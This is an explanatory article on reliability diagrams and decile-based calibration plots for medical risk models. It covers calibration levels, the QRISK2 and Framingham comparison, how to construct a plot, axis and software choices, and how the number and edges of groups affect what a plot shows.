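# Reliability diagrams and decile-based calibration checks for risk models

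## What calibration means and why it is plotted

A risk model is a formula or algorithm that estimates each patient's probability of a particular event within a particular period. Calibration is the agreement between these predicted risks and the rate at which the event then occurs. Analysts usually check it with a graph, which medical statisticians tend to call a calibration plot and weather forecasters a reliability diagram. To draw it, analysts sort the patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups (often ten of equal size), and plot the share of each group who had the event against the group's average predicted risk. If the two are equal, the point falls on the diagonal.

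A predicted risk refers to a particular event over a particular period. QRISK2-2011, a model for British general practice, predicts the risk that a patient's practice will record a first diagnosis of cardiovascular disease within ten years. This covers heart attack, angina, coronary heart disease, stroke and transient ischaemic attack. The inputs include age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. Collins and Altman (2012) tested the model on two million patients in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*. Suppose it gives a 61-year-old man a predicted risk of 20%. That figure would be wrong for his risk of stroke alone, or for his risk over the next five years.

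Ten years later the man has either had a heart attack or not, and neither outcome contradicts the 20% prediction. A single outcome can refute only a prediction of 0% or 100%. To check the 20%, an analyst can collect many men to whom the model gave about that risk and count their heart attacks. If the predictions are right, about 200 of 1,000 such men will have one, and chance alone would rarely push the count below 175 or above 225. A count of 130 would mean that 20% is too high for these men as a group, but it would not show whether 20% was too high for this particular man.

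Grouping patients by their characteristics instead of by predicted risk quickly leaves too few patients in each group to estimate an event rate. In 2016 Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, simulated a model with four predictors of three values each, which makes 81 possible combinations. With 100 patients in the validation set, many combinations had only one patient, so the observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. Real models have more predictors, several of them continuous, so even fewer patients share the same combination.

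Predicted risk also depends on the information the model uses. A second model that used a heart scan result might give the same man a risk of 8%, and both models could be well calibrated, because each would group him with different people and predict that group's event rate correctly.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most reports on risk models lead with discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, or AUC. Among all possible pairs of one patient with the event and one without, it is the proportion in which the patient with the event had the higher predicted risk. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

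The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predictions. If one patient had a predicted risk of 30% and later had a stroke, and another had a predicted risk of 10% and did not, the pair counts in the model's favour. It would still do so if both predictions were halved, to 15% and 5%. Halving every predicted risk therefore leaves the c-statistic unchanged, but it ruins calibration. If the original model was well calibrated, one in five of the patients whose prediction is now 10% will have the event.

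Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in their data, and dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change that. But surgeons often use a 10% probability as the threshold for more extensive surgery. After the division, no woman's probability could exceed 1%, so none would reach that threshold.

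A model can also be well calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. If it gave every patient the population's average event rate, its predictions would match the observed rate in the only group it formed, but its c-statistic would be 0.5. A model needs both calibration and discrimination, and a good score on one is not evidence of the other.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues sorted the meanings of "well calibrated" into four increasingly strict levels: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Most of the later literature uses these names. Each level implies the ones below it.

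Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. The simplest measure is the O:E ratio, the observed number of events divided by the number the model expected, where the expected number is the sum of all the predicted risks:

O:E = (patients who had the event) / (sum of the predicted risks)

An O:E ratio of 1 means that the observed and expected numbers of events agree. The model overpredicts when the ratio is below 1 and underpredicts when it is above 1. In the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour and ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, so the model had expected about 353. In the halving example, a ratio of exactly 1 would become 2. Some papers invert the ratio (Collins and Altman calculated predicted over observed), so it is worth checking which version a table uses before taking 1.2 to mean underprediction.

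Errors in opposite directions cancel in the O:E ratio. For example, a model might predict a risk of 5% for 500 patients, of whom 10% have the event, and a risk of 25% for another 500, of whom 20% do. The expected number of events is 25 + 125 = 150, and the observed number is 50 + 100 = 150. The ratio is exactly 1, although the low-risk patients have twice their predicted risk.

Weak calibration adds a condition on spread, so it would catch this example. On average, the predictions must be neither too extreme (too close to 0% and 100%) nor too moderate (too close to the average). Analysts check this with two regression numbers, the calibration intercept and slope. The condition is weak because a logistic regression fitted in the standard way meets it automatically on the data used to build it, even if the model is badly misspecified. In one simulation, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues generated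 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, then fitted a model that used the raw marker value. The intercept and slope were perfect, but a flexible curve of observed against predicted risk still bent away from the diagonal.

Moderate calibration is what most people have in mind when they use the word. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event, and likewise at every other value. If Y = 1 stands for having the event, the condition is

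P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = r) = r, for every r between 0 and 1.

Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, also use the condition one value at a time, and call a model "calibrated at r" if it holds at that r. This is useful because treatment decisions often depend on a single threshold. They prove that if doctors treat everyone above a threshold that properly reflects the benefit and harm of treatment, and the model is calibrated at that threshold, then no order-preserving adjustment of the risks can improve the results. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove a related result for the whole range of risks. Decisions from a moderately calibrated model are, on average, no worse than treating everybody or nobody, but this isn't guaranteed for a miscalibrated model.

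Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of predictor values. One of the 2016 simulations shows how it differs from the level below. The model overstated the effects of two predictors and understated those of two others, yet its calibration curve lay on the diagonal in 10 million simulated patients. Event rates for particular combinations of predictors fell on both sides of the diagonal. Patients with the same predicted risk had different real risks, but the differences averaged out. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues regard strong calibration as utopian and warn that pursuing it encourages overcomplicated models.

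The calibration plot checks calibration at the moderate level. The check is only approximate when patients are grouped, because patients in the same group do not all have the same predicted risk. A model can overpredict in one range and underpredict in another, as in the example of the 1,000 patients, and the plot shows both errors and where they occur, which no single number can do. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the 2024 guidance, recommends that studies of medical risk models always report a calibration plot, the AUC, a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the event, and a measure of clinical usefulness.

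### What miscalibration costs: QRISK2 and Framingham

Until 2010 the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England, recommended its own adjusted version of the American Framingham equation for estimating cardiovascular risk. Collins and Altman compared that version with QRISK2-2011 in patients from 364 British practices. In men aged 35 to 74, the two had similar discrimination, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.750 for Framingham, but their calibration differed considerably. QRISK2's calibration plot followed the diagonal closely except in the highest tenth of risk, while Framingham overpredicted men's risk by about 5% at every age.

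Doctors at the time offered treatment to people with a ten-year risk of 20% or more. Collins and Altman worked out how many of every 1,000 men each model would put above that line and two lower ones:

| Threshold | QRISK2-2011: men flagged | of whom had an event | NICE Framingham: men flagged | of whom had an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 309 | 38 | 494 | 45 |
| 15% | 191 | 27 | 322 | 36 |
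| 20% | 110 | 18 | 206 | 27 |

(The events are those recorded during follow-up, a median of 5.75 years across the cohort, so 18 in 110 is not a ten-year rate.)

At the 20% threshold, Framingham flagged 206 men and QRISK2 flagged 110. Framingham also found more of the events, 27 against 18, as expected when a model flags more people. But Framingham at 20% flagged about as many men as QRISK2 at 15% and found the same number of events, and Framingham at 15% similarly resembled QRISK2 at 10%. So Framingham's scale ran about five percentage points high, and a doctor who used it with the 20% rule was in effect treating at 15%. There may be good reasons to treat at 15%, but a doctor could do that by setting the threshold at 15% and using a model that is well calibrated at that level.

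To find the same 27 events, QRISK2 had to flag 191 men and Framingham 206, so about 15 of the 96 extra men are due to Framingham's weaker ranking and the rest to its miscalibration.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, use this study to illustrate how a well-calibrated model can be more useful than a competitor with a higher AUC. They give Framingham's AUC as 0.776, which is the figure for women. But Framingham had worse calibration and a lower AUC than QRISK2 in both men (0.750 against 0.771) and women (0.776 against 0.802), so the study does not show calibration outweighing better ranking. It does show how little the AUC reveals about the number of people a model will send for treatment, since the AUCs for men give no reason to expect that one model would flag almost twice as many men as the other.

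In Britain, NICE has used a threshold of 10% since 2014, and its 2023 guideline recommends a newer model, QRISK3, according to Xu, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2024) in *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*. The problem is no smaller at lower thresholds. In the table, Framingham flags 185 more men per 1,000 than QRISK2 at 10%. The United States had a similar problem. In 2013, its cardiology societies published a heart-risk calculator and advised giving statins above a ten-year risk of 7.5%. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that the calculator substantially overestimates risk, which leads to overtreatment under such a rule.

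### Where the plot comes from

Weather forecasters faced the problem of checking probabilities before most doctors did. The US National Weather Service began including probabilities in its public rain forecasts nationwide in 1965, and a forecast of "30%" is as hard to check on one day as a patient's risk is in one patient. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) compared forecast probabilities with how often the event occurred, and judged the results against an "ideal" 45-degree diagonal. In one experiment, two Denver forecasters estimated the probability that the day's high or low temperature would fall within a given range. For ranges 5°F wide, their average probability was 60%, but the temperature fell inside the range 46% of the time. For ranges 9°F wide, the figures were 80% and 66%, so the forecasters were overconfident by about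 14 percentage points in both cases. By 1977, however, Murphy and Winkler concluded from American programmes, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, that forecasters could produce reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

Grouping by tenths became standard in medicine largely through the statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow, who in 1980 based a test for logistic regression models on "deciles of risk". Mishra and colleagues still call the decile version of the graph a Hosmer–Lemeshow plot. Interest in calibration surged later in machine learning, which Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, attribute to the discovery that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier.

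Murphy and Winkler's rain forecasters in St Louis could choose from only 13 probabilities, such as 5%, 10% or 20%, so their forecasts were already grouped. A model like QRISK2 gives almost every patient a slightly different predicted risk, so the analyst has to decide which patients to group together, and that choice affects how the plot looks.

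## How to build a decile calibration plot

The usual choice is ten groups of equal size, called decile groups. The arithmetic fits in a spreadsheet:

1. Choose patients who played no part in building the model, and fix the event and the period over which to count it.
2. Calculate each patient's predicted risk with the model as published.
3. Sort the patients from the lowest predicted risk to the highest, putting patients with identical risks in random order.
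4. Cut the list into ten equal groups.
5. Calculate the mean predicted risk and the observed event rate in each group.
6. Plot the observed rate against the mean predicted risk on a square graph, and draw the diagonal.
7. Draw a histogram of the predicted risks underneath, and print a table of the counts.

### Which patients and which event

A plot drawn on the patients whose data produced the model makes the model look better than it is. Part of this is the weak calibration that logistic regression achieves automatically on its own data. It follows from the standard fitting method, which chooses coefficients that satisfy

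Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 and Σ xᵢⱼ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 for every predictor j,

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the event and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the patient's predicted risk, and xᵢⱼ is the patient's value on predictor j. By the first equation, the expected number of events equals the observed number, so the O:E ratio is exactly 1. The model's log-odds are a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors, so the equations together also force the calibration slope to be exactly 1.

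The rest of the optimism comes from overfitting, because the coefficients partly capture chance variation in the sample that new patients don't share. The manual for CalibrationCurves, an R package, gives an example with simulated data. A logistic regression fitted to 1,000 simulated patients has a calibration slope of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.98) in a second set of patients from the same simulated population.

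In real data the population changes as well. Smits, Brouwer and colleagues (2013), in *Predictability of Persistent Frequent Attendance in Primary Care*, tested a Dutch model that predicts which frequent visitors to a general practitioner will still be frequent visitors in the third year. Among the 3,045 Amsterdam patients used to develop the model, all ten decile points lay close to the diagonal and the slope was 0.99. Among 4,032 patients from the same network six years later, the model overpredicted in eight of the ten groups and the slope was 0.66. The share of patients with the outcome was nearly the same (15% and 16%), so the overall rate would not have revealed the problem. In a third group of 5,462 patients from Eindhoven, the slope was 0.83 and only the top two points were clearly off the diagonal.

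The test patients should also resemble the people the model is intended for. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of UK Biobank, a research cohort restricted to people aged 40 to 69. A good plot from that cohort would not show whether the model works in anyone older or younger. They also warn against using information that doctors would not have had when the prediction was needed. For example, a model meant for use before an operation should not be given measurements taken during it.

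An analyst with only one dataset can use cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on some of the patients and predicts for the others. This removes much of the bias that comes from testing a model on the same patients used to fit it, but it tests the model only in the population that supplied the data.

The plot has to use the same event and time period that the model predicts. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), which accompanies a reporting guideline for prediction studies, requires authors to state both, giving the example of death within 28 days of cardiothoracic surgery. A model that predicts risk at one year and at five years needs two plots. The observed event rate is a simple proportion only if researchers followed every patient for the whole period. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate it.

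### Forming the groups and averaging

Ties matter when a model has few inputs or rounds its output. Suppose 60 patients share a predicted risk of 4.5% and the boundary between two groups falls in the middle of them. If the data file lists patients with the event first, the lower group gets all the events among these patients and the upper group gets none. Ordering tied patients randomly prevents this, and a fixed random seed makes the result reproducible. Alternatively, tied patients can be kept together in groups of slightly different sizes, as happens when software cuts at percentile values instead of counting patients.

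For group g, with n_g patients, the two coordinates are

mean predicted risk: p̄_g = (1/n_g) Σ pᵢ

observed event rate: ō_g = (1/n_g) Σ yᵢ

with both sums running over the patients in the group. Multiplying each by n_g gives the expected and observed numbers of events.

The horizontal coordinate is the group's mean predicted risk because, if the predictions are right, the mean equals the expected event rate. The expected number of events is the sum of the predicted risks, and dividing it by the number of patients gives the mean. No other summary always has this property. Suppose a group of 500 patients includes 200 with a predicted risk of 15%, 100 with 20%, 100 with 25% and 100 with 50%. If the predictions are right, about 30 + 20 + 25 + 50 = 125 patients will have the event, or 25%. The mean prediction is also 25%, so the point falls on the diagonal. Plotting the point at the midpoint of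 the group's range, 32.5%, would wrongly suggest that the model overpredicts by 7.5 percentage points.

Plotting the median would instead make the same faultless model seem to underpredict, because the median in this group is 20%. Some studies plot the median, including *The development and validation of prognostic models for overall survival*, which used it for each of ten risk groups. The choice makes little difference in the lower groups, where the predictions are so similar, but it can move the point a long way in the top group, which usually has a long tail of high risks.

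When patients from several hospitals are pooled, one large hospital can dominate every group. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) adapts the method to this case. The analyst calculates the two averages for each group within each hospital, then combines the results across hospitals with a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between hospitals.

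### A worked example

The table below shows invented data for 5,000 patients who were not in the model's development data and were followed for the full prediction period.

| Group | Patients | Mean predicted risk | Expected events | Observed events | Observed event rate | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 500 | 1% | 5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 500 | 1.5% | 7.5 | 6 | 1.2% | 0.80 |
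| 4 | 500 | 2% | 10 | 9 | 1.8% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 500 | 3% | 15 | 12 | 2.4% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 500 | 4% | 20 | 17 | 3.4% | 0.85 |
| 7 | 500 | 5% | 25 | 21 | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| 8 | 500 | 7% | 35 | 29 | 5.8% | 0.83 |
| 9 | 500 | 11% | 55 | 46 | 9.2% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 500 | 25% | 125 | 95 | 19.0% | 0.76 |
| All | 5,000 | 6% | 300 | 240 | 4.8% | 0.80 |

Group 8 has a predicted risk of 7% and an observed rate of 5.8%, so its point is 1.2 percentage points below the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model overpredicts at that level of risk, because fewer patients had the event than predicted. A point above it means the model underpredicts. All ten points here are below the diagonal.

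The gap between predicted and observed risk grows from 0.3 percentage points in the first group to 6 in the last, but the ratio of observed to expected events is fairly steady at about 0.8. The top group matters most to anyone planning hospital capacity from these predictions, because it accounts for 30 of the 60 predicted events that didn't happen. The first group has the lowest ratio, 0.40, but it deserves very little weight because one more event would have doubled it to 0.80.

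The points on the graph lie near a straight line through the origin with a slope of about 0.8. This differs from the calibration slope, which comes from a regression on log-odds and is close to 1 for these ten points. Multiplying small risks by 0.8 lowers all their log-odds by about the same amount, so the spread of the log-odds barely changes.

### Typical shapes

If every point is on the same side of the diagonal, the predicted risks are too high or too low throughout. In *External validation and update of the International Medical Prevention Registry*, the IMPROVE score, which estimates the risk of bleeding in acutely ill hospital patients, predicted too high a risk in every risk group. The expected number of bleeds was 1.69 times the observed number (an O:E ratio of about 0.59). Riley and colleagues give an example of the opposite, a model for the return of breast cancer within five years.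 In 686 German patients, its O:E ratio was 1.27 and most of its calibration curve was above the diagonal.

When predicted risks are too extreme, the points start above the diagonal, because low-risk patients have more events than predicted, and end below it, because high-risk patients have fewer. Overfitting typically causes this. Riley and colleagues built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 2,188 patients, only 135 of whom died, and tested it on 38,642 others. The O:E ratio was nearly perfect at 1.01, but the calibration slope was 0.72 and predictions above 20% were too high.

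When predicted risks are too moderate, the points tilt the other way, from below the diagonal on the left to above it on the right. The CalibrationCurves manual attributes this to underfitting, where a model captures too little of the relation between the predictors and the outcome, and notes that it is less common.

Real plots often mix these patterns. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2019 article, describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its predictions there were both too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63). They were too high even though the condition was more common in Innsbruck than in the original data (44% against 31%), a difference that might be expected to cause underprediction.

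When a model predicts about the right total number of events but its risks are too extreme, the points cross the diagonal near the average risk. For an uncommon event, this crossing is close to the bottom left corner. A reader who can't make out the points there will see only the overprediction on the right, and may conclude that the model overpredicts at every level of risk.

### Axes and the histogram

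Most software draws both axes from 0 to 100%. On a graph 10 cm square, the first eight points of the invented table, which represent 4,000 of the 5,000 patients, would all be within 7 mm of the left edge and 6 mm of the bottom. Group 8 would be 1.2 mm below the diagonal, less than the width of many plotting symbols. A reader would see a blob on the diagonal and two points to its right, and would probably call the model well calibrated at low risk. Treatment thresholds of 5%, 7.5% and 10% all fall in or beside that blob.

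A second panel that covers only 0 to 12% on both axes solves most of this. At the same printed size, group 8 is 10 mm below the diagonal and group 9 is 15 mm below. Only the top group falls outside this range, so the full-range plot should stay next to the smaller-range panel.

The other remedy is a logarithmic scale on both axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. With axes from 0.1% to 100%, an O:E ratio of 0.8 puts a point about 3 mm below the diagonal at every level of risk, which makes the steady proportional error in the table easy to see. But the log scale also magnifies the least reliable point's distance from the diagonal. Group 1, which has only one event, would be 13 mm below the diagonal, while group 10, which accounts for half the excess, would be only 4 mm below. A group with no events can't be plotted at all, because zero has no logarithm.

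Riley and colleagues recommend a square plot with undistorted axes and warn that uneven spacing can hide miscalibration in some regions. A log scale spaces values unevenly, so it is better as an addition to the ordinary plot than as a replacement. If there is room for only one extra graph, the zoomed panel is safer because it keeps the spacing even.

A histogram of predicted risks belongs under the plot because equal-sized groups hide how the predictions are spread. Each decile point represents a tenth of the patients, whether their risks span half a percentage point or sixty. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, attribute much of the ambiguity in reading these diagrams to variation in how the forecasts are distributed and to the different ways of grouping them. In the heart attack example, nine of the ten groups had average predictions below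 20%, and the top group averaged about 40%. The worst miscalibration was above 40%, where the plot had no point. A histogram shows that some patients have predictions beyond the last point, and a smoothed curve, which Riley and colleagues consider essential, shows how well calibrated those predictions are.

A histogram also helps readers judge how much a visible error matters. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model for patients with iron deficiency anaemia. Calibration was good for predicted risks below 17.5%, which included about 92% of the patients. Above that level, a predicted cancer risk of 30% on the graph corresponded to an observed risk of around 20%. These patients would count as very high risk with either figure, so the error would probably change few decisions.

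The table of counts should accompany the graph so that readers can recalculate the O:E ratio, merge groups, or notice that a striking point depends on one event. The caption should also state which patients the plot describes, since plots from the fitting data and from new patients can look alike. The TRIPOD+AI checklist includes the same item for every performance estimate.

### Software and its defaults

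Several common programs draw the plot, but few of them draw ten equal groups unless the analyst asks.

In Python, scikit-learn's `calibration_curve` uses five bins of equal width by default, so the first covers predicted risks from 0 to 20%. If the top group of the invented table had the mix of risks in the earlier example (15% to 50%), more than 4,500 of the 5,000 patients would fall into the first bin. The graph would have only three points, because the function drops empty bins without a warning. Setting `n_bins=10` and `strategy='quantile'` produces decile groups. The function correctly uses the mean prediction as the horizontal coordinate, but it returns only the two coordinates, so the analyst has to count the patients and events separately. Version 1.10 added an option that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the sample size, rounded up, which would be 18 for 5,000 patients.

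In R, the `val.prob` function in the rms package draws a smoothed curve and adds grouped points only if the analyst requests them. Its help page, *Validate Predicted Probabilities*, lists three ways to request them, including `g=10` for decile groups. Both axes run from 0 to 1 unless the analyst changes `lim`, so points for low-risk groups crowd into the lower-left corner by default. The CalibrationCurves package also draws a smoothed curve by default. For Stata, Riley and colleagues cite the `pmcalplot` module.

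Published calibration plots do not always use ten groups. In *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies*, Park, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts whether drug treatment before surgery will clear a breast tumour, using 1,412 patients from nine cohorts outside the development data. They plotted four equal-sized groups for all patients together and for each of three tumour subtypes. With ten groups, each point in the subtype plots would have represented fewer than 55 patients.

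## Choosing the number and edges of the groups

Using ten groups is a convention, and the calculation also works with other numbers. In *Calibrate* (2022), Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues trace the convention's influence to 1920, when Hallenbeck sorted rain forecasts into a table of ten bins ("bin" is the machine-learning word for a group). Changing the number of groups or their edges can produce a very different plot from the same patients and predictions.

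### Equal counts, equal widths or clinical thresholds

Equal-count groups, such as deciles, put the same number of patients behind every point, so no point depends on a handful of patients, although it may still depend on a handful of events. The points also cluster at the predicted risks that are most common among the patients. In the invented table of 5,000 patients, eight of the ten points have a predicted risk of 7% or less, and only one is above 11%. Equal-count groups therefore suit questions about typical patients but are a poor way to learn about high-risk patients, who are often the ones doctors most want a model to find.

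Equal-count groups also work poorly when a model gives many cases the same value. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six language models answer questions and report their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 for 68.4% of its answers, so six of ten equal-count groups would contain only 100s. Medical scores that add up a few points can have a milder version of this problem. When there are so few distinct values, it is simpler to plot one point for each.

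Equal-width groups divide the risk scale instead of the patients, for example into 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. The points spread across the whole graph, and very high predictions get their own points. But when most patients are at low risk, the first group contains most of them. With ten equal-width groups, about 4,000 of the 5,000 invented patients would share one point.

*Explainable diffusion–perfusion radiomics using apparent diffusion coefficient and arterial spin labeling* tested a model that uses brain scans to predict whether a glioblastoma, a type of brain tumour, has lost a molecular marker called ATRX. It divided the 106 patients by predicted risk into three equal-width groups, which held 88, 11 and 7 patients. In the first group the average prediction was 5.8% and the observed rate was 12.5%, but the group covered every risk from 0 to 33%, so the plot could not show where in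 that range the model went wrong. In the last group the average prediction was 80%, and two of the seven patients had the outcome. That is low enough to suggest real overprediction, but one more event would have moved the point by 14 percentage points.

The third option is to put the edges where treatment decisions change. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* did this for two American models of ten-year heart risk, using four risk categories. The 2013 calculator had O:E ratios between 0.50 and 0.64 in all four categories, while its successor, PREVENT, had ratios from 0.81 to 1.15. The models' c-statistics were almost identical (0.730 and 0.727), so nearly all the information about which model would lead to too many statin recommendations came from the category table.

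Groups based on guideline thresholds match the way doctors use a model, but they can be very unequal in size, and they go out of date when the thresholds change. Two models also sort patients differently, so their "intermediate risk" groups contain different people.

### Wide groups hide errors and narrow groups add noise

Suppose, in another invented example, that a top decile group holds 250 patients with a predicted risk of 15% and 250 with a predicted risk of 35%, and that the true rate is 25% in both halves. The average prediction is 25%, so apart from chance the point sits on the diagonal, even though the model is wrong by 10 percentage points for every patient in the group. Splitting the group by predicted risk reveals the error, because it gives one point at 15% predicted and 25% observed, well above the diagonal, and another at 35% predicted and 25% observed, well below it.

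The general reason is short. Write d(r) for the true event rate among patients with predicted risk r, minus r. A group's distance from the diagonal estimates the average of d(r) over its patients, and

|average of d(r)| ≤ average of |d(r)|.

Grouping can hide miscalibration but, chance aside, cannot create it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved this for any choice of groups in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. They also proved that for any fixed edges, there are data on which the grouped error is zero while the true error is at least 49 percentage points.

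That worst case is contrived. Errors cancel within a group only if d(r) changes sign there, which means the true calibration curve crosses the diagonal. Many models have one such crossing. In an overfitted model, it tends to be near the average risk, and for an uncommon event the first equal-width group contains both that point and most of the patients.

Making the groups narrower reduces cancellation but leaves fewer events in each. For the invented data, the exchange looks like this:

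| Equal-count groups | Patients in each | Expected events in the lowest group | Mean predicted risk in the highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 40 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 18% |
| 10 | 500 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 20 | 250 | 1.25 at most | 25% or more |
| 100 | 50 | 0.25 at most | 25% or more |

With 100 groups, the 30 lowest would together contain the 11 events from the first three deciles, so at least 19 of those groups would have an observed rate of 0%, however good or bad the model was.

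This problem also occurs in real studies with far fewer groups. *Prediction of cardiovascular disease risk in women* plotted PREVENT's predictions by decile. Among 3,983 women from the general population, predicted and observed risks agreed closely in the low and middle deciles. Among 911 women with polycystic ovary syndrome or a partial form of it, each decile had only about 91 women and few events, and the model appeared to overpredict in some deciles and underpredict in others. That zigzag is typical of noise, so it would be a mistake to look for a clinical explanation of each deviation.

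Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the trade-off exactly for a related problem: models that predict a whole distribution for a continuous outcome. If such a model is calibrated, the outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of their predicted distributions, and an analyst can check this by counting how many land in each of N equal bins. With n observations, the largest number of bins that still allows a test to detect an error of size ε is

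N_max = n²ε⁴ / (8z²), rounded down,

where z is the normal quantile at 1 − R/2, and R is the highest acceptable sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. For 5,000 observations, an error of 0.127 and R = 0.1, the limit is 303 bins. The error in this example rises and falls 50 times across the scale. Ten bins would each cover exactly five full waves, so the error would cancel completely.

The figure of 303 does not apply to a risk model with only 240 events among 5,000 patients, but the relationship between the limit and the size of the error is still useful. If the error were half as large, the limit would fall by a factor of 16, to about 19 bins. An analyst who wants to detect subtle miscalibration therefore needs fewer groups or many more patients.

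*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to set the number of groups in proportion to the cube root of the sample size, much as scikit-learn's new option does. But this rule doesn't account for the number of events. With 18 groups, the lowest group in the invented data would have at most 1.4 expected events.

### The gap around a treatment threshold

In the invented table, the average predicted risk is 11% in group 9 and 25% in group 10, so the plot has no point between those values. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more, the plot gives almost no evidence about calibration near that threshold.

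Software often joins the points with a line, which at a predicted risk of 20% would pass through an observed rate of about 15.5%. That value is interpolated between two group averages. Suppose the top 500 patients again consist of 250 with a predicted risk of 15% and 250 with 35%, and that 95 of them had the event, as in the table. If 30 of the events were in the lower half and 65 in the upper, the observed rates are 12% and 26%, and the 20% threshold separates the two halves correctly. If the split was 47 and 48, both halves have a rate of about 19%, but the model would select only the upper half for treatment. The decile point is the same in both cases. The table also doesn't show how many patients are above the threshold. Here it is 250, but it would be all 500 if the predictions in the group ran from 21% to 29%.

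Analysts sometimes do the reverse and take a threshold from the edge of a group. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* describes a model for depressed young people. In its training data, the rate of suicide attempts was 4.8% in the ninth decile and 42.9% in the tenth, so the researchers defined high risk as a score above the 90th percentile, which was 0.121. The position of this jump depends partly on the grouping. With five groups, the top fifth would have had a rate of about 24%, and the same reasoning might have put the cut-off at the 80th percentile. A decile edge marks a share of the patients and does not reflect the benefits and harms of treatment.

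Putting a group edge at the 20% threshold does not show calibration there either, because the points for the groups on each side may both be far from 20%. Checking calibration at the threshold requires a smoothed curve or a group centred on the threshold, such as all patients with predicted risks from 15% to 25%. *Prediction model for aortic dissection, aortic aneurysm, and peripheral artery disease* used both five equal-count groups and a curve. Predicted and observed risks matched reasonably well across the five groups, but the curve dipped slightly below the diagonal near a predicted risk of 2%, the threshold of interest.

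Another remedy is to make the groups smaller where the risks are high. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, tested a model that predicts death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. The model was built on MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Only 11.6% of the test patients died, and the researchers decided that ordinary quantiles would not work. They kept ten groups but moved each cut from quantile q to quantile q^(1/5), which moves the first cut from the 10th percentile to the 63rd and the last from the 90th to about the 98th.

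They tested the model on 6,407 intensive care stays at Stanford, where this rule would have put about 4,040 stays in the lowest group and 134 in the highest. Ordinary deciles would have been feasible, with about 640 stays in each group and about 650 deaths overall. The skewed groups show more detail among the sickest patients but leave only one point for nearly two-thirds of the stays. On the invented data, the rule would divide roughly the 500 highest-risk patients into four groups of 104 to 142 people, which would probably put a point or two in the gap between 11% and 25%.

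The analyst must also choose the exponent, and Röösli and colleagues advise adapting it to each dataset. Giving each group the same number of expected events is simpler and has a similar effect. Ten groups of 30 expected events each would also split the 500 invented patients at highest predicted risk, who account for 125 expected events, into about four groups.

### How much the result depends on the scheme

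Dimitriadis and colleagues show how much a reliability diagram can change with the number of groups. Their example uses 86 daily forecasts of the probability of rain the next day in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. They plotted the same forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups and got three very different diagrams. The one with ten groups has a sharp upward spike at a forecast probability of about 25%, which is missing from the diagram they drew with a method that chooses the groups automatically.

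With ten groups, each would hold fewer than nine forecasts on average, so one extra rainy day can move a point by more than 10 percentage points. The 9-group, 10-group and 11-group versions also have no edges in common between 0 and 100%, so changing the number of groups can move a few borderline days into different groups.

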